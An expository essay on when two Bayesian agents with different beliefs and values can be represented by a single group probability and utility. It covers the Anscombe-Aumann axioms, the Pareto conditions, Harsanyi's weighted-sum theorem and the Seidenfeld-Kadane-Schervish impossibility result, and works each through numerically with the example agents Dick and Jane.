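# When Bayesian agents who share preferences can choose as one Bayesian agent

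## Bayesian agents, acts and shared preferences

In decision theory, a Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility to each possible outcome of its choices, and prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Two such agents often agree on an action for different reasons. For example, two business partners may both want to insure a warehouse, one because she thinks a fire is likely, the other because he thinks a fire is unlikely but would be ruinous. When two agents agree in this way, is there a single set of beliefs and values that would justify the action for both?

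For a single action the answer is easy, since her beliefs and values justify buying the policy and so do his. The question is harder if the partners want a joint set of beliefs and values that is neither hers nor his but preserves every preference they share. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that this is impossible for two agents who differ in both beliefs and values. Their theorem uses a model of choice that the statistician Frank Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1963.

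### States, prizes and acts

The model has a list of states, which are ways the world may be. Exactly one state is true, and the agent does not know which. The model also has a list of prizes, which are the outcomes the agent cares about. An act assigns to each state a lottery over prizes with known chances. For example, an act might give an even chance of an umbrella if it rains and a one-in-three chance if it does not.

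Anscombe and Aumann called such an act a horse lottery. As Bastianello and Vergopoulos explain in *About Subjective Probability* (2023), the metaphor separates two kinds of uncertainty. Everyone agrees on the chances of a roulette wheel, but no one knows the chance that a given horse will win, and two sensible people may judge it differently. In a horse lottery, the race comes first, its winner determines which roulette wheel is spun, and the wheel determines the prize.

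To find the expected utility of an act, the agent first averages the utilities of the prizes within each state, using the roulette chances. She then averages those results across the states, using her own probabilities:

EU(f) = P(s₁) × U(f in s₁) + P(s₂) × U(f in s₂) + … , with one term for each state.

Utility here measures strength of preference on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, like the Celsius scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Suppose she is indifferent between a trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has 3/4. Changing Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5 gives Bangkok 4 and leaves all her choices the same. Because the scale is arbitrary, her utility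 numbers cannot be compared with a friend's. Even if the two of them rank every trip and every lottery identically, she may love Cardiff while her friend merely dislikes it least.

The same device measures belief. The agent compares a bet that pays the best prize if a certain horse wins and the worst prize otherwise with a roulette lottery over the same two prizes. Her probability that the horse wins is the roulette chance of the best prize at which she is indifferent between the two. Bastianello and Vergopoulos call the roulette chances a yardstick.

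### The four axioms

An observer has to infer an agent's probability and utility from the agent's preferences. Anscombe and Aumann showed that this is possible whenever the preferences meet certain axioms. *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025), a University of Pittsburgh lecture, states these as four axioms.

The most basic axiom is ordering, which requires that the agent find at least one of any two acts to be as good as the other (completeness) and that her preferences not run in a circle (transitivity). The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to swap C for A ends up with A again and less money. Completeness has weaker support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, it is doubtful that an agent ought to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people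 reaching the age of sixty.

Independence requires that if the agent prefers f to g, she still prefers the option containing f when each is mixed with the same third act h at the same known chance. The part that the two options share makes no difference. Many people break this axiom in a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised. In one version there are a hundred tickets. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing in both options, many people prefer the gamble on $2,500, although both options changed in the same way. Decision theorists still disagree about whether this is a mistake.

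The Archimedean axiom, also called continuity, rules out prizes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, outweighs everything else. If f is better than g and g is better than h, then f with a small enough chance of h is still better than g, and h with a small enough chance of f is still worse than g. For example, people who say they would never risk death for $10 will still accept the small risk of death in crossing a road to pick up a $10 note.

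Finally, state-independence means that the agent ranks roulette lotteries the same way in every state to which she gives some weight. Someone who wants an umbrella in the rain but would rather not carry one in the sun violates it, unless the modeller describes the prize by its effect on her, such as staying dry or having something to carry.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks acts as if by expected utility, using a probability P over states and a state-independent utility U over prizes. If she strictly prefers at least one act to another, P is unique, and U is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit.

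### Dick and Jane

Consider two Bayesian agents, Dick and Jane, one event E that may or may not occur, and three prizes. Both agents rank r* best, r_* worst, and r in between. The zero and unit of each agent's utility scale are arbitrary, so let both set U(r_*) = 0 and U(r*) = 1. This does not imply that r* would please them equally. P(E) and U(r) then describe each agent completely. Dick has P(E) = 0.1 and U(r) = 0.1, and Jane has P(E) = 0.3 and U(r) = 0.4.

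A bet that pays r* if E occurs and r_* otherwise is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 to Dick and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 to Jane. The same arithmetic gives the value of any other act.

| Option | Value to Dick | Value to Jane |
|---|---|---|
| r for certain | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| r* if E occurs, otherwise r_* | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| r_* if E occurs, otherwise r* | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| r* if E occurs, otherwise r | 0.19 | 0.58 |
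| 0.2 chance of r*, otherwise r_* | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Dick and Jane would both rather bet against E than on it. Both must also prefer the bet on E, which gives r* if E occurs and r otherwise, to r for certain, because the bet is never worse and may be better. But given a choice between the bet on E and the roulette lottery with a 0.2 chance of r*, Dick takes the lottery and Jane takes the bet.

Sharing a preference ordering can mean ranking every act alike, which is a very strong condition for Bayesian agents with state-independent utilities. If Dick and Jane ranked all acts alike, they would agree on the roulette chance that matches the bet on E, so they would have the same probability for E. They would also agree on the chance that matches r, so they would have the same utility for r. Any difference in their beliefs or values therefore makes them rank some acts differently. For example, they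 rank the bet on E and the lottery with a 0.2 chance differently because 0.2 lies between their probabilities for E, 0.1 and 0.3.

This depends on the utilities being state-independent. Dick's value for an act that gives x if E occurs and y otherwise is 0.1 × U(x) + 0.9 × U(y), which equals 0.5 × [0.2 × U(x)] + 0.5 × [1.8 × U(y)]. So an agent who thought E as likely as not, but gave every prize much less weight if E occurred, would rank all acts exactly as Dick does. Preferences therefore don't determine a unique probability if utility may vary with the state.

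Agents can also share preferences in a much weaker sense, where a shared preference is a strict preference for one act over another that every agent holds. Dick and Jane have infinitely many of these, although they differ in both belief and value. Their shared preferences are transitive but do not rank all the acts, because Dick and Jane disagree about some pairs. The problem of compromise is whether one probability and one utility can produce a complete ranking that preserves every shared preference.

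### The group as one agent

This formulation treats Dick and Jane as a single agent making a single decision, which some economists have thought illegitimate. J. M. Buchanan held that only individuals have ends, so the question of whether a group is rational cannot arise. He added that if groups did have ends of their own, it would be a "logical inconsistency" to judge them by their members' values. The philosopher Isaac Levi replied in *Conflict and Social Agency* (1982) that economists already treat a family as one consumer with one set of preferences and a budget. One can redescribe a family's choice as a process among its members, but one can also redescribe a person's choice as a process among neurons, and nobody concludes that the person did not choose. On the charge of inconsistency, Levi pointed out that a person can aim to promote other people's welfare, and an institution can do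 the same for its members.

On Levi's account, something is an agent if it has beliefs, values and choices that can sensibly be criticised by the norms of rational choice. This seems enough to justify asking the question about Dick and Jane. But it doesn't settle what those norms are, and Levi thought that both persons and groups can act rationally while a conflict in their values remains unresolved. It is therefore a further assumption that a rational group must have one probability and one utility.

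The set-up also differs from a game. In a game, each player has her own list of moves, what she gets depends on everyone's moves, and she asks what she should do given what the others will do. The standard solution, Nash equilibrium, is a combination of moves in which no player would gain by changing only her own move. Dick and Jane share one list of acts and will carry out one act together. Neither has a private move or a threat to make, and the model assumes that both report their probabilities and utilities honestly. Dick's 0.1 and Jane's 0.3 are their probabilities after they have talked as much as they want.

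### The Pareto conditions

A minimal requirement on a group's preferences is that they respect agreement among its members. This requirement is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto and has a weak and a strong form. The weak Pareto condition requires the group to strictly prefer one act to another if every agent does. The strong Pareto condition requires this whenever at least one agent strictly prefers the first act and no agent prefers the second.

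One pair of options in the table shows the difference between the strong and weak conditions. Dick is indifferent between r for certain and the bet on E, which are each worth 0.1 to him. Jane prefers r, which is worth 0.4 to her, to the bet, which is worth 0.3. The strong condition requires the group to prefer r, but the weak condition allows any preference between the two because Dick has no strict preference. It is disputed whether even the weak condition is reasonable when agreement rests on offsetting differences, as it does for the two partners and their warehouse.

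A Bayesian compromise is a single pair (P, U) for the group that satisfies the weak Pareto condition and is not just one member's pair. A group model that copies one member's probability and utility is an autocratic solution, which economists usually call dictatorship. It always satisfies the weak condition, because the copied member shares any preference that everyone holds. It can still fail the strong condition. A group that copied Dick would be indifferent between r and the bet on E, as Dick is, even though Jane prefers one of them. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) traces the difficulty of compromise to a tension between the Pareto principle and "social rationality", the assumption that the group is itself an expected-utility maximiser. It also proves a new impossibility for agents whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability.

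The weak condition considerably limits the preferences Dick and Jane can have as a group. Both prefer r* to r_*, so the group must as well, and it can assign those prizes utilities of 1 and 0, as its members do. Two numbers, P(E) and U(r), then describe the group. Both agents prefer any roulette lottery with more than a 0.3 chance of r* to the bet on E, and both prefer the bet to any lottery with less than a 0.1 chance. The group's P(E) must therefore lie between 0.1 and 0.3. By the same reasoning, its U(r) must lie between 0.1 and 0.4.

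On a graph with P(E) along one axis and U(r) along the other, these limits form a rectangle with Dick at the lower left corner and Jane at the upper right. The midpoint, where P(E) = 0.2 and U(r) = 0.25, is a natural candidate for compromise. A compromise must lie inside the rectangle, but that is not sufficient. The limits come from comparisons that test belief alone or value alone, and most acts, such as "r* if E occurs, otherwise r", depend on both.

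## Compromise when the agents agree on beliefs or on values

Suppose Dick and Jane agree about how likely E is and differ only in how much they like r. The rectangle of possible compromises then shrinks to a line with Dick at one end and Jane at the other. The same happens if they agree about r and differ only about E. In both cases, every point between them is a compromise that preserves all their shared preferences. This follows from a theorem about weighted sums, which the economist John Harsanyi published in its original form in 1955.

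### The weighted-sum theorem

Harsanyi considered lotteries whose probabilities everyone agrees on. He assumed that each person and society as a whole maximise expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, give a short geometric proof of a more general theorem, which Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, applies to the acts of Anscombe and Aumann. For Dick and Jane, the result is that any group that maximises expected utility and satisfies the weak Pareto condition must value every act f by the formula

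EU_group(f) = (1 − w) × EU_Dick(f) + w × EU_Jane(f),

where w is a fixed number from 0 to 1.

To see why, take any two acts f and g and calculate how much expected utility Dick, Jane and the group each gain if the group switches from g to f. These three numbers are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. The points for all pairs of acts form a convex set, which means that the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. It is convex because acts can be mixed at known chances, and the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts. The set is also symmetric about zero, because exchanging f and g reverses the sign of all three numbers.

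The weak Pareto condition rules out any point at which Dick and Jane both gain and the group does not. These forbidden points form a convex region too. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat plane can always be placed between two convex sets that have no point in common. Here the plane must pass through zero, because the set of gains contains zero and the forbidden region comes as close to zero as one likes. But a set that is symmetric about zero cannot lie on only one side of such a plane unless it lies entirely within it. So all the gains satisfy a single equation:

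c × (group's gain) = a × (Dick's gain) + b × (Jane's gain).

None of a, b and c is negative, because the forbidden region lies on one side of the plane. c is also not zero, because a switch from r_* to r* gives Dick and Jane a gain of 1 each. If c were zero, a + b would be zero too, so all three would be zero and there would be no plane. Dividing by c gives the weighted sum. The same switch gives the group a gain of 1, so the two weights add to 1.

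The step about c works only because Dick and Jane agree about something. If Jane's preferences were the exact reverse of Dick's, they would share none, so every group ranking would satisfy the weak Pareto condition. The group could then rank acts by something neither of them cared about, as De Meyer and Mongin show.

The choice of Pareto condition determines the signs of the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Harsanyi's 1955 version allows negative weights. It requires only that society be indifferent whenever every member is, and a society that wanted one member to do as badly as possible could still meet that requirement. The weak Pareto condition excludes negative weights if the members agree about at least one pair of acts, and the strong condition then excludes zero weights too.

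Conversely, any ranking by such a weighted sum satisfies the weak Pareto condition, since an average of two gains is a gain. But the ranking may not be one that a Bayesian agent could have. For that, the group needs a single P and a single U such that, for every state s and prize x,

P(s) × U(x) = (1 − w) × P_Dick(s) × U_Dick(x) + w × P_Jane(s) × U_Jane(x).

Each side of the equation is the value of an act that gives x in state s and r_* in every other state. The equation is easy to solve if Dick and Jane have the same probabilities or the same utilities.

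### A common probability

Suppose Dick and Jane both have P(E) = 0.1 but keep their utilities for r, 0.1 and 0.4. Their shared probability is a common factor on the right-hand side of the equation, which becomes P(s) × [(1 − w) × U_Dick(x) + w × U_Jane(x)]. So the group keeps the shared probability and uses a weighted average of the utilities. Its utility for r is 0.1 + 0.3w, which ranges from Dick's 0.1 at w = 0 to Jane's 0.4 at w = 1. Every value of w between 0 and 1 gives a Bayesian compromise.

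For example, suppose the choice is between the act "r* if E occurs, otherwise r" and a lottery with a 0.15 chance of r*. Dick values the act at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and Jane values it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. Both prefer it to the lottery, which is worth 0.15 to each of them. A group with U(r) = 0.25 values the act at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325. This is halfway between 0.19 and 0.46, so it is also above 0.15.

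Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example about fruit to explain why utilities should be added rather than combined in some other way. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, but both like bananas best and coconuts least. Suppose a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like (an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob) or both get coconuts. Now suppose instead that the toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like, while the other gets a coconut. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. If neither minds which toss is used, the Pareto principle implies that the two tosses are equally good.

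If we set the value of two coconuts at zero, the toss that treats Ann and Bob alike is worth half the value of both getting their fruit. The toss that picks a winner is worth half the value of Ann alone getting hers plus half the value of Bob alone getting his. Since the tosses are equally good, the value of both getting their fruit is the sum of the values of each alone getting it.

This argument depends on a common probability. If Ann wins on heads in both tosses, Bob wins on heads in one and on tails in the other. He is indifferent between the two tosses only if he thinks the coin is fair.

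### A common utility

Now let Dick and Jane both have U(r) = 0.1 but keep their different probabilities for E, 0.1 and 0.3. The group keeps their shared utility and uses a weighted average of their probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool. Its P(E) is 0.1 + 0.2w, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. Dick still values "r* if E occurs, otherwise r" at 0.19, and Jane now values it at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. With P(E) = 0.2, the group values it at 0.28, again halfway between them.

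Mongin describes an insurer who is considering selling a new policy and asks a panel of experts to rank possible versions of it. If the experts judge outcomes exactly as the insurer does, for instance by the firm's profit, they can differ only about how likely various claims are. The insurer can then respect every preference the experts all share by averaging their probabilities.

With only two states, any probability between Dick's and Jane's is a linear pool for some choice of weights. With three or more states, the weak Pareto condition excludes many alternatives to linear pooling. Suppose Dick gives three states the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and Jane gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Every linear pool also gives the third state 0.2. The logarithmic pool with equal weights takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each state and rescales the results to add up to one, which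 gives the third state about 0.224. A group that used it would rather bet on the third state than take a lottery with a 0.21 chance of the same prize, although Dick and Jane both prefer the lottery.

If the members have a common utility, a group that must respect all their shared preferences has to pool their beliefs linearly. But linear pooling isn't the best method for every purpose. For example, pooling and then learning from new evidence can give a different result from learning first and then pooling.

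### What fixes the weights

Under the theorem, any w strictly between 0 and 1 gives a compromise, and an observer can work out which value a group uses from the group's preferences. For example, suppose that Dick and Jane share P(E) = 0.1 and that the group is indifferent between r for certain and a 0.25 chance of r*. Then U(r) = 0.25, so w = 1/2.

Dick's and Jane's utilities both run from 0 to 1 only by convention, so w = 1/2 is not automatically fair. If Jane's scale ran from 0 to 10 instead, her weight relative to Dick's would have to be ten times smaller to leave the group's ranking unchanged. To claim that particular weights treat Dick and Jane equally, one has to compare how much is at stake for each.

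One way to make the comparison is to add a principle of impartiality. On Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Together with Harsanyi's theorem, this implies that everyone's utility should be measured on the same scale. But the principle makes sense only if Ann's level of well-being can be compared with Bob's. John Broome held that the theorem presupposes such comparisons, and Richard Jeffrey held that they can be derived from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them, because the weights only relate each person's separate scale to the moral scale. This seems right for Dick and Jane, since the proof of the weighted-sum formula doesn't require comparing what r* means to one of them with what it means to the other.

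Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, fixes the weights in another way, by asking how a group's preferences should change when its members' preferences change. He proposes six axioms. One is that the group treats all its members alike. Another is that the group's ranking of the other acts must not depend on members' preferences about redundant acts, meaning acts that every member finds exactly as good as some other act on the list. For groups of three or more, only one rule satisfies all six axioms. The group averages its members' probabilities equally and adds up their utilities, after rescaling each person's utilities so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. Applied to Dick and Jane, this rule gives w = 1/2.

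Under this rule, everyone's best and worst outcomes count as equally far apart, so the weights depend on which prizes are on the list. Suppose Dick and Jane share P(E) = 0.1 and discover a fourth prize, with utility 2 on Dick's current scale and 0.5 on Jane's. We must then halve Dick's other utilities so that his scale again runs from 0 to 1. The summed utilities of r_*, r and r* become 0, 0.45 and 1.5. This moves r from 0.25 to 0.3 of the way from r_* to r*, even though neither Dick nor Jane has changed their mind about the three original prizes. The rule therefore seems more like a convention for giving people equal influence than a measure of what each has at stake.

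When the members have a common utility and differ only in their probabilities, it would be natural to base the weights on how well informed each person is. But the weighted-sum formula has only one weight per person, so a group that gave Jane more weight because she had more to lose would also give more weight to her opinion about E, even if she knew nothing about it. Brandl derives a broader class of rules that avoid this by giving each person one weight for beliefs and another for utilities. These rules satisfy only a restricted Pareto condition, which applies to acts whose outcomes are equally likely according to every member.

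### Hammond's agents and their own rewards

The economist Peter Hammond found in 1981 that if people have different beliefs, then in general no compromise exists, even if they have the same tastes. This seems to contradict the results for a common utility, where Dick and Jane can compromise by linear pooling despite their different beliefs.

This is because the agents in Hammond's model each care only about their own reward. Two people can have the same taste for money and still disagree about who should get it. Suppose that r* is an outcome in which Dick and Jane each receive $100, r_* is one in which neither receives anything, and r is one in which only Dick receives $100. If each cares only about their own money, then U(r) is 1 for Dick and 0 for Jane, so they have different utilities for the outcomes that the group has to rank. If they also disagree about E, they differ in both beliefs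 and values, and the theorem of Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish rules out a compromise.

Linear pooling requires the members to agree about the group's outcomes. Dick and Jane would agree if all the money went into a joint account and they cared only about its balance. They could then average their probabilities for E and preserve every shared preference. Like Hammond's agents, who care only about their own rewards, Ann and Bob each care only about their own fruit. They can still compromise because they agree that the coin is fair.

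## Why no compromise exists when both beliefs and values differ

If Dick and Jane differ only about E, or only about r, every point on the line between them is a compromise. If they differ about both, they are at opposite corners of a rectangle. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved that those two corners are the only points in the rectangle that preserve every preference Dick and Jane share.

### The theorem

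The theorem concerns two agents who each satisfy the four axioms of Anscombe and Aumann. It assumes that:

- the agents give different probabilities to at least one event;
- their utilities differ by more than the choice of zero and unit;
- both agents strictly prefer some prize r* to some prize r_*;
- the group satisfies the same four axioms as its members;
- the group satisfies the weak Pareto condition.

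It follows that the group's preferences are exactly those of one of the two agents. There are two autocratic solutions and no Bayesian compromise.

Dick and Jane both prefer r* to r_*, so both give these prizes utilities of 1 and 0, and their utilities can differ only if there is a third prize. With only two prizes, they could disagree only about the probability of E. The result also assumes that utilities don't vary with the state, for the group as well as for its members. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), by the same three authors, lets utilities vary with the state and finds that compromises then exist, but only under very restrictive conditions.

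### Two acts that exclude the midpoint

Simple bets restrict the group's P(E) and U(r) to the rectangle. To exclude points inside it, we need acts whose value depends on both P(E) and U(r).

The simplest such act gives r if E occurs and r_* otherwise. Its value is P(E) × U(r), which is 0.01 for Dick and 0.12 for Jane, an average of 0.065. But an agent at the midpoint of the rectangle, with P(E) = 0.2 and U(r) = 0.25, values the act at 0.05. Averaging beliefs and values separately gives a different answer from averaging expected utilities, because the average of two products is generally not the product of the averages.

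This does not yet break the weak Pareto condition, since 0.05 still lies between 0.01 and 0.12. A violation requires a choice in which Dick and Jane both prefer one act and the midpoint agent prefers the other, as happens with acts F and G. In both acts, any chance not listed goes to r_*, and e is a small positive number.

| Act | If E occurs | If E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.8 chance of r | 0.035 + e chance of r* |
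| G | 0.215 − e chance of r* | 0.2 chance of r |

Writing P for P(E) and U for U(r), the expected utilities are

EU(F) = 0.8 × P × U + (0.035 + e) × (1 − P)

EU(G) = (0.215 − e) × P + 0.2 × U × (1 − P).

Subtracting and collecting terms gives

EU(F) − EU(G) = (P − 0.2) × (U − 0.25) − 0.015 + e.

The product is (−0.1) × (−0.15) = 0.015 for Dick and 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 for Jane. So the first two terms cancel for both, and each prefers F by exactly e. The product is zero at the midpoint, so the midpoint agent prefers G whenever e is less than 0.015.

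With e = 0.01, F gives a 0.045 chance of r* if E does not occur, and G gives a 0.205 chance of r* if E occurs. This gives the following values.

| Agent | P(E) | U(r) | Value of F | Value of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0485 | 0.0385 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1275 | 0.1175 |
| Midpoint | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0760 | 0.0810 |
| Dick's belief, Jane's utility | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0725 | 0.0925 |
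| Jane's belief, Dick's utility | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0555 | 0.0755 |

The last two rows are the other corners of the rectangle, where one member supplies the group's beliefs and the other supplies its values. This division of labour does worse here than the midpoint, because the group prefers G by 0.02 rather than 0.005, though it might seem sensible if, say, Jane knew more about E and Dick would receive the prize.

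Dick and Jane prefer F to G for opposite reasons. Dick prefers F because it is worth more to him if E does not occur (0.045 against 0.02), which he thinks is very likely. If E occurs, he would rather have G (0.205 against 0.08). Jane would rather have F if E occurs (0.32 against 0.205) and G if it does not (0.08 against 0.045). She prefers F overall because she thinks E is likely enough for the first comparison to outweigh the second.

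The midpoint agent prefers G whether or not E occurs. If E occurs, F is worth 0.2 to this agent and G is worth 0.205. If E does not occur, F is worth 0.045 and G is worth 0.05. So no change in the group's probability for E would make it prefer F as long as its utility for r stayed at 0.25.

### Excluding every other point

With e = 0.01, the acts F and G exclude the midpoint but not every point in the rectangle. A group very close to Dick still prefers F. To exclude it, we need to make e smaller.

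Consider groups that average both beliefs and utilities, giving Jane the weight w in each case. Such a group has P(E) = 0.1 + 0.2w and U(r) = 0.1 + 0.3w. Substituting these into the formula gives

EU(F) − EU(G) = e − 0.06 × w × (1 − w).

This is negative for every w between about 0.21 and 0.79 when e = 0.01, and between about 0.017 and 0.983 when e = 0.001. A group that gives Jane a weight of 0.05 prefers G whenever e is below 0.00285. As long as Jane and Dick both have positive weight, some positive value of e is small enough to produce a violation.

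The argument also covers points away from the diagonal. Everywhere in the rectangle, P is within 0.1 of 0.2 and U is within 0.15 of 0.25, so the product (P − 0.2) × (U − 0.25) is at most 0.015. It reaches 0.015 only if both differences are as large as possible and have the same sign, which happens only at Dick's and Jane's corners. At any other point the product falls short of 0.015, and a group at that point prefers G whenever e is smaller than the shortfall.

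Changing the method of averaging therefore cannot help. If the group pools beliefs logarithmically with equal weights and takes the geometric mean of utilities, it has P(E) of about 0.179 and U(r) = 0.2. This point is still inside the rectangle, and with e = 0.01 the group prefers G by about 0.004. Brandl's broader class of rules can give Jane's beliefs and utilities different weights, but the result is also a point in the rectangle, so it fails too unless it is Dick's or Jane's corner.

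### The general formula

The argument does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose the agents have probabilities p₁ and p₂ for E and utilities u₁ and u₂ for r, with p₂ > p₁ and u₂ > u₁. Let m = (p₁ + p₂)/2, n = (u₁ + u₂)/2, and c = (p₁u₂ + p₂u₁)/2. We then define the acts as follows.

| Act | If E occurs | If E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1 − m chance of r | c + e chance of r* |
| G | n − c − e chance of r* | m chance of r |

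The difference in expected utility becomes

EU(F) − EU(G) = (P − m) × (U − n) − k + e, where k = (p₂ − p₁)(u₂ − u₁)/4.

Each agent prefers F to G by e, and the midpoint agent prefers G whenever e is less than k. For Dick and Jane, k is 0.2 × 0.3 / 4 = 0.015. If the agent with the higher probability for E has the lower utility for r, we can swap the names of E and "not E" and use the same construction.

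The constant k is positive whenever the agents differ in both respects, however slightly. For example, suppose Dick has P(E) = 0.20 and U(r) = 0.30, and Jane has P(E) = 0.22 and U(r) = 0.34. Then k is 0.02 × 0.04 / 4 = 0.0002. If e = 0.0001, Dick and Jane both prefer F by 0.0001, but the midpoint agent prefers G by 0.0001.

This kind of violation is less serious when the differences are small. If r* were worth a million dollars more than r_*, and Dick and Jane valued money in proportion to its amount, 0.0001 would correspond to $100. Halving both differences divides k by four. In practice, a group whose members nearly agree might reasonably average their opinions and ignore violations of this size. The theorem is only about whether violations exist, and that changes abruptly. As long as Dick and Jane differ about both E and r, however slightly, only two points avoid a violation. If their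 difference about E disappears, every point on the line between them does.

The argument also extends to any number of states and prizes. If the agents' probabilities differ, they differ on some event E, and if their utilities differ, they differ on some prize r. If r is better than r* or worse than r_*, its utility lies outside the range from 0 to 1, and we can replace r with a lottery that gives a small chance of r and otherwise an equal chance of r* or r_*. Both agents will value this lottery at close to 0.5, but their values will differ slightly.

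The group also cannot copy Dick on some questions and Jane on others. Suppose the group shares Dick's probability for E and his utility for r. If Dick and Jane assign different utilities to another prize, then by the same argument the group must match one of them on both E and that prize. It already matches Dick on E, so it must share his utility for the prize. Similarly, applying the argument to r and any other event on which their probabilities differ shows that the group must share Dick's probability for that event. Where Dick and Jane agree, the weak Pareto condition makes the group agree with them.

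### A second proof

The weighted-sum theorem gives a shorter proof. Since the group must rank acts by a weighted average of Dick's and Jane's expected utilities, it is enough to show that no single probability and utility produce the same ranking.

Suppose Dick and Jane have equal weights. We can calculate what the average implies for an act that gives one prize in one state and r_* in the other.

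| State in which the group receives the prize | Value if the prize is r | Value if the prize is r* |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.065 | 0.2 |
| Not E | 0.185 | 0.8 |

For a Bayesian agent with a state-independent utility, each entry in this table is the probability of the state times the utility of the prize. The ratio of the entry for r to the entry for r* must therefore be the same in both rows. But the ratio is 0.325 if E occurs and about 0.231 if it does not, so the group values r more highly, relative to r*, when E occurs.

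The group values r differently in different states, even though neither Dick nor Jane does. This is because each agent's weight in the group's average for a state is proportional to the probability that agent gives the state. Jane gives E a probability of 0.3 and Dick gives it 0.1, so her valuation of r gets three quarters of the weight in E, and the group's valuation is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.325. If E does not occur, Dick's valuation gets more weight, because he gives "not E" a probability of 0.9 and Jane gives it 0.7.

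As a result, the group would prefer r to a 0.28 chance of r* if E occurs, and the reverse if E does not occur. This violates the state-independence axiom. The group's preferences still satisfy the ordering, independence and Archimedean axioms, because a weighted average of expected utilities preserves all three.

Other weights do not solve the problem. If Jane has weight w, the average gives the bet on E a value of 0.1 + 0.2w, which must be the group's P(E). It gives r for certain a value of 0.1 + 0.3w, which must be the group's U(r). The act that gives r if E occurs and r_* otherwise has an average value of 0.01 + 0.11w. For a Bayesian group this has to equal P(E) × U(r), so

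0.01 + 0.11w = (0.1 + 0.2w) × (0.1 + 0.3w) = 0.01 + 0.05w + 0.06w².

This simplifies to 0.06 × w × (1 − w) = 0. The only solutions are w = 0, which is Dick, and w = 1, which is Jane. In the first proof, e had to stay below this same expression, 0.06 × w × (1 − w). The expression measures the gap between the group's averaged expected utility and the expected utility it would calculate from its averaged beliefs and values.

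In general, 0.06 becomes the difference in the agents' probabilities for E times the difference in their utilities for r. So the equation has a solution with w strictly between 0 and 1 only if the agents assign the same probability to E or the same utility to r.

Mongin uses a version of this argument that deals with all states and prizes at once. For two agents it runs as follows. Adding up the group's values for a prize over all the states shows that the group's utility must be the weighted average of Dick's and Jane's. If we substitute this into the requirement that the group's values be products of a probability and a utility, we get an equation that must hold for every state s and prize x:

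(1 − w) × U_Dick(x) × [P(s) − P_Dick(s)] + w × U_Jane(x) × [P(s) − P_Jane(s)] = 0.

When x is r*, both utilities are 1, and the equation becomes

(1 − w) × [P(s) − P_Dick(s)] + w × [P(s) − P_Jane(s)] = 0.

When x is r, the utilities are 0.1 and 0.4. Subtracting 0.1 times the equation for r* from the equation for r removes Dick's term and leaves

w × 0.3 × [P(s) − P_Jane(s)] = 0.

So either w = 0 and the group copies Dick, or the group has Jane's probability in every state. In the second case, the equation for r* reduces to (1 − w) × [P_Jane(s) − P_Dick(s)] = 0. Since Dick and Jane assign different probabilities to E, w must be 1, and the group copies Jane's utility as well.

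Both proofs use roulette lotteries with known chances, but these lotteries do not cause the problem. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility has no such lotteries and instead assumes that events can be divided into parts as improbable as one likes. Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, used Savage's axioms and also found that sufficiently diverse beliefs and values lead to dictatorship. Deriving the weighted sum takes more work in that theory, but the algebra that follows is much the same.

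### Other versions of the Pareto condition

The weak Pareto condition allows a group to copy Dick or copy Jane, but the strong Pareto condition rules out both. Dick is indifferent between r and the bet on E, while Jane prefers r. The strong condition therefore requires the group to prefer r, but a group that copied Dick would be indifferent.

Copying Jane fails too. Jane is indifferent between the bet on E and a lottery that gives a 0.3 chance of r*, but Dick prefers the lottery. The group must therefore prefer the lottery, whereas a group that copied Jane would be indifferent.

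The strong condition implies the weak one, so any Bayesian group that satisfied the strong condition would have to copy Dick or Jane. But copying either of them violates the strong condition, so no Bayesian group can satisfy it. Mongin proves this for any two agents whose probabilities differ and whose utilities are neither the same nor exact opposites.

A natural fix is to copy Dick's preferences but let Jane decide whenever he is indifferent. This rule satisfies the strong condition. If neither agent prefers the second act and at least one prefers the first, then either Dick prefers the first act, or he is indifferent and Jane prefers it, so the rule ranks the first act higher.

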